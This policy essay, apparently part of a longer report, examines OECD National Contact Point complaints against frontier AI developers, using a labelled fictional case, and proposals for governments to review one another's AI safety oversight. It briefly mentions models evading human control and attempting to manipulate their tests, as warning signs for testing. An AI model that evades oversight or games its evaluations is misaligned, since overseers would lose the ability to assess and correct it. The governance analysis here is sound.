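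The US government is the only outsider that has clearly delayed the release of frontier models. It acted on its own view of national security, and did not need to show that Anthropic or OpenAI had broken a promise. It can therefore act quickly, but its decisions are hard for anyone else to predict or check. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as a de facto licensing system. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the testing framework, according to The Information. A developer can therefore lose weeks of sales while the public and foreign regulators examining the same model are not told what the testers found.

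## Could a National Contact Point hear a complaint about a frontier AI developer?

The Seoul commitments give outsiders no way to challenge a developer that breaks them, but the OECD Guidelines let anyone with a legitimate interest in an issue complain about a company to a National Contact Point (NCP). The Guidelines have explicitly covered harm from new technology since 2023, so an NCP could probably accept a complaint about a frontier developer's safety testing, though getting the developer to change its conduct would be much harder.

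### What the Guidelines now ask of AI developers

Until 2023 the Guidelines' chapter on science and technology was mainly about sharing know-how with the countries where companies operate. The Guidelines, which governments revised that year, now recommend that companies carry out due diligence on the harm their innovations could cause, and that those developing new technology try to anticipate it.

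The OECD published its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* on 19 February 2026 to show what this means in practice. The guidance is voluntary, and the OECD warns companies not to rely on it as a blueprint for complying with the law. But the OECD suggests that NCPs use it when deciding on alleged violations of the Guidelines, so a complainant can cite it.

The guidance applies to companies that supply, build or use AI systems. For a developer of frontier models, the advice that the OECD gives under its six steps of due diligence would involve roughly the following:

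1. Adopt policies, including thresholds for how much risk the company will tolerate, and give the board and senior managers responsibility for them.
2. Identify possible harms by reviewing test results and consulting experts outside the team that built the model. This includes risks that arise before release, such as theft of the model or misuse inside the company.
3. Prevent or reduce those harms, for example by securing the model's weights, releasing it in stages, or training a smaller model if the company is not confident that it can make the planned one safe.
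4. Track the results, including whether the company is keeping its own commitments, perhaps with outside audits.
5. Report publicly on risks, evaluations and the voluntary initiatives the company has joined.
6. Help to repair any harm the company has caused or contributed to. The OECD lists NCPs among the bodies that can support this.

Under the Guidelines' advice on tracking and reporting, a company that signed the Seoul commitments should check whether it is keeping them and tell the public, and an NCP can ask whether it has done so.

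The OECD's advice on when to stop is weaker than the Seoul promise. Seoul signatories said they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below a threshold. The OECD asks a developer to stop development and deployment when significant harm is imminent or severe harm is already occurring, which could be too late for a risk such as an engineered pandemic.

### What the guidance leaves out

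The OECD calls its approach "risk-agnostic", meaning it describes a process for dealing with any risk and leaves each company to decide which risks matter most. OECD Watch was disappointed that the text did not set out the many ways AI can harm people and the environment. It also criticised the OECD for ignoring repressive governments as users of AI, and for only implying that other AI standards are weak on remedy and on consulting the people affected. According to Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, the trade union body TUAC also objected to the risk-agnostic approach and wanted the text to acknowledge collective bargaining.

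Some of this criticism goes too far. The OECD tells companies to consider whether the user is a police force or an intelligence agency, and warns them against helping to repress peaceful protest. One of its eight examples of high-risk uses covers AI that makes chemical, biological or nuclear weapons easier to develop. But the list omits cyberattacks and loss of human control over a model, although several frontier developers cover these risks in their own frameworks.

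The OECD also does not say how much testing is enough. Its suggestions are examples that companies may adapt or skip, and it calls due diligence "a standard of improvement" rather than perfection. This approach suits a clothing company that can raise its suppliers' wages year by year better than a developer if a single release could do irreversible harm.

### AI complaints so far

NCPs received 13 complaints about information and communication companies in 2025, nearly double the sector's historical average, according to the OECD. The sector includes telecoms operators and social media companies as well as AI companies, so the figure does not show how many complaints concerned AI. Two cases decided that year involved automated systems. In one, the Dutch NCP criticised Uber over the partly automated closure of drivers' accounts.

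The other complaint was about surveillance. In December 2024, Justice Beyond Borders and Justice for Iran complained to the Canadian NCP about Genetec, a Montreal company whose software combines video surveillance, access control and automatic licence plate recognition. The groups alleged that Iranian partners were selling the software in Iran, where government bodies could gain access to it and use it to abuse human rights.

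Canada's National Contact Point (2025) closed the case in under five months. According to Justice for Iran, the NCP decided that the alleged sales did not warrant further consideration and declined to offer mediation. OECD Watch, however, lists the outcome as an agreement and reports that the complainants had wanted an exchange of information rather than mediation. The NCP recommended that Genetec consider publishing a single human rights policy and more information on its due diligence, and it followed up in March 2026. It made no finding on whether the software had helped anyone commit abuses.

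The NCPs decided both cases before the OECD published its AI guidance, so neither case tested it. No NCP appears to have ruled on how a frontier developer tests its models. Campaigners have also taken complaints elsewhere. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *OpenAI faces complaint to UN Special Procedures* reports one made to UN human rights experts about OpenAI's alleged effects on the climate.

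### A hypothetical complaint

Suppose that a fictional developer called Larkfield has its headquarters in California and has signed the Seoul commitments. In its safety framework, Larkfield promises that before each major release, outside biologists will test whether the model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. In January 2027 it releases a new model with a safety report that does not mention the test. A former employee tells a campaign group that Larkfield skipped it to meet the launch date.

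The group can complain, because any individual or organisation with a "legitimate interest" in resolving the issue may do so, according to *NCP Grievance Mechanism* from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The former employee could complain too, but NCPs accept a much larger share of complaints from campaign groups than from individuals.

The group could file with the US NCP, because Larkfield operates from the United States. If a Dutch subsidiary signs Larkfield's contracts with European customers, the group could also file in the Netherlands, and the two NCPs would agree on which of them leads. The NCP in the company's home country usually leads, so the US NCP is more likely to do so. But the Dutch NCP led the Uber case because of a Dutch subsidiary's contracts, so it would help the group to emphasise Larkfield's European sales.

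| Chapter of the Guidelines | What the group could argue | Larkfield's likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| General policies (due diligence) | Larkfield released the model without properly assessing a severe risk | Other tests covered the risk |
| Disclosure | It did not tell the public that it had departed from its framework | Details would help rivals or attackers |
| Consumer interests | Customers relied on a safety promise that was untrue | The framework is not advertising |
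| Science, technology and innovation | It did not act on a harm that it had anticipated | It took other precautions |

The due diligence argument is the strongest. If Larkfield skipped the test, it failed to assess a risk that it had itself identified as severe. The disclosure argument covers the other possibility, that Larkfield ran this important evaluation but didn't report on it. Larkfield could respond by citing confidentiality, which the OECD accepts as a reason to withhold some information. The consumer argument is weak unless Larkfield mentioned its safety tests when selling the model.

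The NCP could make recommendations even if it took the case no further than the initial assessment, as happened with Genetec. Mediation offers the best chance of a concrete result. Larkfield might agree to run the missing test, let an independent biologist see the results in confidence, and publish a log of later changes to its framework. If mediation failed, the NCP would publish a final statement, almost certainly with recommendations and possibly with a determination that Larkfield had not observed the Guidelines. About a year later, it might ask what Larkfield had done in response.

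A complaint filed in February 2027 would end in July 2029 if it took 29 months, the average in 2025. By then Larkfield would probably have replaced the model more than once. A complaint is therefore a poor way to stop a dangerous release, though it might change how the company handles later ones.

### Where the complaint could fail

Larkfield would probably begin by arguing, correctly, that the NCP has no authority over the Seoul commitments. An NCP judges conduct against the Guidelines, and breaking a promise made elsewhere does not in itself breach them. The group would have to present the broken promise as evidence of poor due diligence.

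Basing a complaint on the Guidelines has one advantage, which is that they apply equally to a developer that never signed a commitment or that filled its framework with phrases such as "may consider". But the NCP would still have to decide what counts as adequate testing, which the OECD has not settled. The Hague appeal court faced a similar problem in the Shell case, where it accepted that the company had a duty on climate but found no percentage in the Guidelines for how much it had to cut emissions.

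The group also has no victim to point to, because nobody has made a virus with Larkfield's model. But the Guidelines cover potential harm, and the OECD expects companies to consider risks that are unlikely but very severe. In 2025 Canada's National Contact Point (NCP) concluded a case about harm that never occurred. MTI Energy had reportedly sought to buy Chevron's interest in a gas project in Myanmar. The purchase fell through, but the NCP still thought the company's approach deserved examination, and recommended a public human rights policy and more openness about due diligence. The group would do better to complain about the missing test than about a possible pandemic.

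Larkfield could add that a terrorist who misused the model would be to blame, not the company that made it. Under the Guidelines, a company that contributes to harm should stop contributing and help repair the damage. If the harm is only linked to its products through someone else, it should use its influence over that party. The OECD illustrates the difference with a firm that sells software for monitoring workers. The firm contributes to harm if it sells the software, without enough safeguards, to an employer with a record of union busting. It does not contribute if a university buys the software for research and then secretly uses it to monitor its own staff.

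A general-purpose model with millions of users looks more like the university's case. But the OECD also expects developers to consider foreseeable misuse, and Larkfield foresaw this one, as its own framework shows.

Proving the complaint may be the hardest part. Larkfield holds any test results, and an NCP cannot make it hand them over. OECD Watch's *National Contact Point complaints* (2024), a guide for complainants, advises collecting evidence for the strongest claims before deciding which to raise. The group has the former employee's account, and it can compare the framework with the safety report. Larkfield might show the NCP other material on condition that the group never sees it, as Shein did in France. Few NCPs could assess biological test data, since most have the equivalent of two full-time staff or fewer.

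Even with good evidence, the group might not get a finding if the American NCP led the case. That office received 16 per cent of all complaints in the three years to 2025, more than any other, but it has traditionally mediated and made recommendations without deciding whether a company observed the Guidelines. If Larkfield refused to mediate, the group could expect recommendations at most.

The group could get around this by complaining about a different company. Suppose a Dutch pension fund owns shares in Larkfield. The OECD suggests that investors raise concerns with AI companies, file shareholder resolutions where necessary and consider selling if nothing else works. The Dutch NCP, which does make determinations, could examine what the fund had done. The fund may own too little of Larkfield to have much influence, but a shareholder is usually harder for managers to ignore than a campaign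 group. A complaint about one of Larkfield's customers would probably achieve less. The OECD concedes that customers may be unable to leave because so few companies develop general-purpose AI.

### Small changes that would help

All the adherents would have to agree to any change in the Guidelines, but the OECD can add to its AI guidance more easily. It planned to launch an online tool to accompany the guidance in the week of 29 June 2026 and to update it through consultation, according to the Australian National Contact Point's *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026). The OECD could use the tool to say that an unexplained departure from a company's own safety framework is a sign of poor due diligence. OECD Watch has said it will urge the OECD to focus on the leading risks.

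Each NCP has its own procedures for handling cases, and 17 changed theirs in 2025. An NCP could set a short deadline for complaints about a model already on sale, and begin by checking only whether the promised test took place. If its government employs AI testers, one of them could examine the results without sharing them with the complainants.

The US government could also let its NCP make determinations, which would matter most because so many frontier developers are American. The government has been willing to delay their models on security grounds, but its retreat on foreign bribery suggests it has little interest in judging American companies by OECD standards.

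Developers could act without waiting for governments. They could promise in their safety frameworks to take part in NCP mediation and to show disputed test results in confidence to an expert both sides accept. A company that had run its tests would lose little by making this promise.

Regulators could give a complaint more force. A developer that breaks its own framework risks a fine under California's SB 53, and the European Commission's AI Office can demand documents that an NCP cannot. If an NCP accepted the complaint, officials in either place could take that as a reason to ask Larkfield for the test results without waiting for the final statement.

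## Could governments review one another on frontier AI safety?

A complaint to a National Contact Point deals with one company at a time and takes more than two years on average. Governments could instead check whether other governments make the AI developers on their territory test their models, much as parties to the Anti-Bribery Convention check whether other parties prosecute exporters for foreign bribery. No government has yet agreed to such a review, but researchers and former officials have published several designs. Most borrow from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) or from similar bodies in aviation and shipping.

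### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) contains the most detailed design. Two of its 12 authors worked at Microsoft. The paper proposes that governments create an International AI Organization, which would certify countries and leave each country's own regulator to supervise companies. Aviation already works roughly this way. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets safety standards for national authorities, and the United States does not let a country's airlines open new American routes if that country's authority falls short of the standards.

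To earn a certificate, a country would need the right laws and the capacity to enforce them. In one version, it would license:

- any frontier model whose training takes more than about 10²⁴ calculations, before the company builds it;
- companies that train models above a certain size;
- data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips, which could not rent computing power to unlicensed companies.

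Countries that failed certification would lose trade. Certified countries would ban imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling chips to those countries. If a German carmaker designed its brakes with a model from an uncertified country, it could not sell the cars in participating markets.

Trager and colleagues suggest making the import ban a condition of certification. Every certified country would then already have the ban in its law, so the penalty would apply unless someone acted to stop it. Governments would not need to agree on a joint punishment each time, as they had to in the first campaign against tax havens. Trager and colleagues admit that if one large market left, others could relax their bans.

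The ban would also be hard to apply. A customs officer cannot tell by inspecting a brake which AI model helped design it, and software crosses borders without passing through customs. The proposal acknowledges that export control rules would have to develop before they could deal with these problems.

In *The Pope and Anthropic agree* (2026), Shlomit Wagman, who once chaired FATF's risk group, makes a broader case for the same model. She argues that finance is a better comparison than nuclear weapons because private companies build AI on commercial infrastructure that already spans the world. Under her proposal, governments would agree on a few severe risks and on criteria that measure results, since technical rules would soon be out of date. Independent panels would judge both countries and companies, and those that passed would gain access to markets. She wants a coalition as wide as the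 G20 to support the plan.

Wagman credits FATF with changing behaviour at scale, but there is much stronger evidence that it led to new laws than that it reduced money laundering. An AI version of it could fail in the same way if governments passed a law and hired testers without making any model safer.

The G7 founded FATF and later wrote the Hiroshima code for AI developers. In *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model for the G7*, Shankar proposes FATF as a model for the code. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) considers the effect of international standards on poorer countries. If future rules limit access to powerful AI in badly governed places, those countries will need help to meet the standard, or they will lose the technology because they lack the officials to comply.

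### Accepting one another's tests

Some more modest proposals resemble the OECD's chemical testing system. Several governments have set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models, and each could accept the others' results. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) explains that developers might want this to avoid giving every institute a different form of access and undergoing repeated tests that produce the same evidence. If the institutes agreed on the steps for testing a particular danger and their governments wrote them into regulation, those steps would become an international standard. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), which recommends a treaty, also says that institutes would need to recognise each other's results.

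*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) counts three published joint exercises by the institutes, in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. The last one tested AI agents, and the United States did not take part. The members renamed their network late in 2025, dropping the word "safety", and the paper found no later published exercise as of November 2026. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) calls the network's coordinating role increasingly nominal. Even when the network was most active, institutes used it to compare methods, not to accept one another's results in place of their own.

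Recognition also has little value until governments require the tests. Chemical companies wanted governments to accept foreign data because regulators in each country already required test data. Britain's institute, by contrast, cannot make a developer disclose anything, change a model or delay a release. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) describes plans to build up testing or evaluation in Canada, the EU, Nigeria and Singapore, but none of these plans puts a duty on developers. The EU's AI Act does so separately, so recognition is most likely to start saving developers money in the EU.

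### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China, whose companies lead the field, have begun to talk about AI. After a summit in Beijing in May 2026, China announced a dialogue on AI, but the American government at first issued no matching statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. After a second summit in September, both governments said in nearly identical wording that they would hold their next exchange on risks and benefits in November and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

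US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, on 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. An incident channel carries only what a government decides to report, so on its own it has the same weakness as the OECD's survey of AI policies.

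The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US think tank, thinks that sharing methods of testing for dangerous abilities, such as finding new pathogens or evading human control, could be one of the most valuable results of such talks. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, wants the two countries to go further and agree in advance on warning signs that would require specified kinds of development to slow or stop. These could include a sharp rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, or more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests. She accepts that perfect verification is impossible, and wants cheating to be detectable and its consequences serious enough that keeping the agreement is the rational choice.

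### How a review could run

These proposals can be combined with the features that worked best in the OECD's reviews. The table lists what each government might need in its law and how examiners could tell whether the government used that law.

| Requirement in national law | What examiners would check |
|---|---|
| Developers report large training runs and test for agreed dangers before release | Whether the regulator knew about every large model trained in the country |
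| The regulator can demand test results and run its own tests, including on models that a company uses only internally | The regulator's files on several models, which the examiners pick |
| The regulator can delay or stop a release | Whether it has done so, and its reasons in cases where it did not |
| Developers report serious incidents, and the law protects staff who raise concerns | Accounts from current and former staff and outside researchers |
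| Commercial interest and rivalry with other countries may not decide a case | Letters between ministers and the regulator |

The last requirement copies Article 5 of the Anti-Bribery Convention, and governments would find it the hardest to accept. In the BAE case, the most important letters became public through a lawsuit, so the rule would work only where a government is willing to open its files or domestic courts can make it do so.

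Two other countries would supply the examiners, probably staff of their own AI institutes. They would visit for about a week, read the files and watch the regulator's testers at work, as inspectors watch a national programme check a chemical laboratory. The regulator would keep the models. Trager and colleagues also leave contact with companies to national regulators, partly because states with leading developers fear that an international inspector would pass on their secrets.

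Consensus minus one would be a poor rule for approving the report, because a single friendly government could force the group to change the text. Such favours would be more likely in an AI group than in the Working Group on Bribery, since many members would depend on the United States or China for chips, models or military protection. If the group had 20 members and a report needed approval from three-quarters of the other 19, the reviewed country would need five friends to block it instead of one. But the United States and China might refuse to join on those terms.

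After a bad report, other governments could stop recognizing the country's safety tests. Suppose they required tests before a model went on sale, and accepted the results of any regulator that had passed review. A developer sells $50 million worth of services a week abroad and replaces its model every 26 weeks. If its home regulator fails review, foreign regulators run their own tests, and sales abroad start six weeks late. The developer loses $300 million, which is nearly a quarter of what the model would have earned abroad and 300 times California's maximum fine for a single violation. It would have a strong reason to ask its own government for a better regulator, as banks do when FATF grey-lists their country. Foreign governments would also lose nothing by imposing the delay, since they would only be protecting their own public.

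### Two countries that matter most

The Working Group has 46 parties, but only a handful of countries have frontier developers, and most of the leading developers are in the United States and China. If those two countries reviewed only each other, consensus minus one would let each decide the other's report alone.

Frontier AI would be easier to monitor, however, because reviewers would follow perhaps two dozen developers, whereas the Working Group looks for secret payments by many thousands of exporters. The supply of the specialised chips these developers need is highly concentrated, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that American export controls already limit China's access to computing power. But access to computing power is much more widely spread than chip manufacture, and running a finished model takes far less of it than training one. Concentration therefore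 helps reviewers find new frontier models but does little to show who is using existing ones.

The group could also include countries that buy AI services but have no developers of their own. These countries bear the risks of a bad model too, and there are many more of them. They would attract less suspicion of spying for a competitor when they examined the United States or China. They could not force either country to change its law, but they could decide whether to accept its tests.

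China's absence from the OECD and the Anti-Bribery Convention is a reason against choosing the OECD as host, but it is little evidence of whether China would accept review, since China has been a member of FATF since 2007 and undergoes its evaluations. An AI body could also be independent of the OECD, as FATF is. A greater risk is that rival groups form. In July 2026 China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) reported a deal on a new international body. Trager and colleagues suggest that a few aligned countries could start and add others later, as FATF did. But if the group began with American allies, Beijing could easily see it as one side in a contest.

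### Looking at models nobody has released

An examiner of bribery enforcement can read court files and newspapers, but the evidence about an unreleased model is inside the company that developed it. A government may not want a rival country's experts to see that evidence. Some states have reportedly joined the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, partly to learn technical secrets.

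Examining the regulator instead of the model avoids much of this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit, proposes another approach. A central technical body could test declared models, but member countries would not gain access to models they had not trained. Some tests also need only the access an ordinary user has, while others require access to a model's weights or internal activity.

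In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), Shih, Song and colleagues, a group of Chinese and Western researchers, describe three complementary verification methods: people who oversee the work, mathematical proofs about a computation, and checks built into the computing infrastructure. They caution that the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, leading figures from all the major developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support work on such tools.

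None of this would reliably reveal a secret project. A regulator with excellent files may still be unaware of some models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that testing products on sale would also miss large private uses, such as cyberattacks or unsafe research. The design by Trager and colleagues leaves out military AI. A review could therefore be useful for showing that a government supervises its commercial developers properly, but it could not show that the country has no dangerous model.

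### No agreed definition of danger

The Convention could define a bribe in a sentence, but no comparable definition exists for a dangerous capability. A test that finds no such capability does not prove that the model lacks one, because a better method might reveal it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a limit on the number of calculations performed in training as a stand-in, because understanding of AI safety is still underdeveloped. Such a limit is precise but becomes outdated. Trager and colleagues gave 10²⁴ as an example in 2023, whereas the EU's presumption of systemic risk starts at 10²⁵, and better algorithms let developers get more from each calculation.

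The chemical system shows one way round the problem. It standardises the tests and leaves each government to interpret the results. AI institutes could do the same, for instance by agreeing on the tasks, how hard testers try to draw out an ability, and the records they keep. Examiners would then ask whether the regulator ran the agreed test before release, which has a yes or no answer. This would catch a government that skipped the test, but not one that ran it, found something alarming and allowed the release anyway.

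The standard for bribery was also less settled than its definition suggests, because the Convention leaves open how much enforcement is enough. An AI review would probably start with the same vagueness about enforcement and a less settled definition.

### Reviews slower than releases

Suppose a group had adopted a report on the United States in February 2026, the month OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. On the Working Group's timetable, the written follow-up would be due two years later. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only five months after GPT-5.3-Codex.

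The objection has less force if the review concerns laws and regulators, which change slowly. Teams visit each national chemical inspection programme only about once every ten years, and the system still works because foreign regulators constantly use the test data and can question it. An AI group could also question governments every quarter, as the Working Group does. If a regulator cleared a model that showed one of Wagman's warning signs, that could trigger an early review.

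The slowness of these reviews matters more for models that could do irreversible harm. No international body could meet, read a report and vote before a launch planned for next week. Only a national regulator could block it, so the most a review can do is make sure that a regulator with that power exists and uses it.

### Developers outside the regime

If developers in reviewed countries hold models back, developers elsewhere may gain their customers, just as companies from countries outside the Convention took up bribery where their rivals had stopped. The import ban that Trager and colleagues propose improves on the Convention here, because a developer in an uncertified country would lose access to the richest markets, whereas a Chinese construction company that won a contract through bribery kept it.

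The ban protects sales better than it protects people. If a terrorist used a model that Europe had banned to make a virus, the virus could still reach Europe. Developers also publish some models for anyone to download, which leaves no sale to forbid. Limits on chips address these problems more directly because they make the model harder to build.

But chip limits would have to serve two conflicting purposes. To attract China, the group would need to offer chips to countries that pass review, but many Americans support chip controls in order to stay ahead of China whatever its safety record. Anthropic, for example, describes democracies' substantial lead in compute as an advantage they should avoid squandering. Trager and colleagues expect a certificate to be necessary for buying chips but probably not sufficient, so a Chinese official could reasonably doubt that it was worth getting.

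### Who would push for it

In the 1990s the United States spent years pressing other governments to ban foreign bribery. But it skipped the third joint testing exercise on AI, and in February 2025 it and Britain declined to sign the Paris summit's statement on AI. Most of the research on verification sets aside the problem of weak political will. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, for instance, assumes substantial political will from the start.

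The best reason to expect a change is that the commercial motive behind the American campaign against bribery is returning. AI developers now face binding rules in the EU and California, and the US government has delayed some of their releases. These limits would hurt them less if Chinese companies faced similar ones, and their July 2026 request for verification tools is consistent with that interest.

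Bonucci and Daniel think an argument about fair competition persuades governments focused on national interest more readily than talk of integrity. They admit the argument can also work against rules, since the United States justified its retreat from fighting bribery as a way to help its own companies compete. An American government could decide that freeing its AI developers from rules would protect them better than imposing rules on their rivals.

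The EU is the most plausible backer other than the United States. It has a large market and can already fine developers and restrict their sales, though it has few frontier developers of its own. A group of importing countries led by the EU could make recognition valuable without American leadership. Such a group would have much less influence over models that companies or governments use only in their home countries, which may include the most dangerous ones.

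### What could start without a treaty

AI institutes could adopt the most useful parts of peer review themselves. They could publish a common method for testing one danger, such as help with cyberattacks, and then send teams to watch one another use it. The visiting team would publish its report even if the host disagreed. An institute that had passed could ask the others to accept its results, at first only for deciding which tests they could skip. The visits would take some travel and staff time, though officials in several parties to the Anti-Bribery Convention already complain of too many overlapping reviews.

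Institutes could also publish the names of developers that refuse them pre-release access. In Britain nobody has to tell Parliament or the public when a developer refuses. A list might drive away companies that now co-operate voluntarily, so institutes would do better to announce the policy first and give developers a few months to agree terms.

Developers could accept outside checks before any law requires them. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed rules that would require large developers to publish a risk report at least every six months and hire an independent evaluator with no financial ties to them. The Decoder explains that a system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from choosing the most lenient one. Several companies could set up such a system together, perhaps through the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body. Companies could also share general data on how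 capabilities grow with computing power, which reviewers could use to keep thresholds up to date. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* considers this sharing manageable for both commercial and national security.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) already sorts countries into tiers, using criteria that include whether they have signed co-operation agreements on AI, investigated cases jointly or issued rulings or decisions about foreign AI providers. Bonucci and Daniel report that parties to the Anti-Bribery Convention resist anything that looks like a league table, and that governments can game one. They prefer comparisons by theme. For AI, one such comparison might show how, and how long before release, each country's regulator found out about the last five large models trained on its territory.
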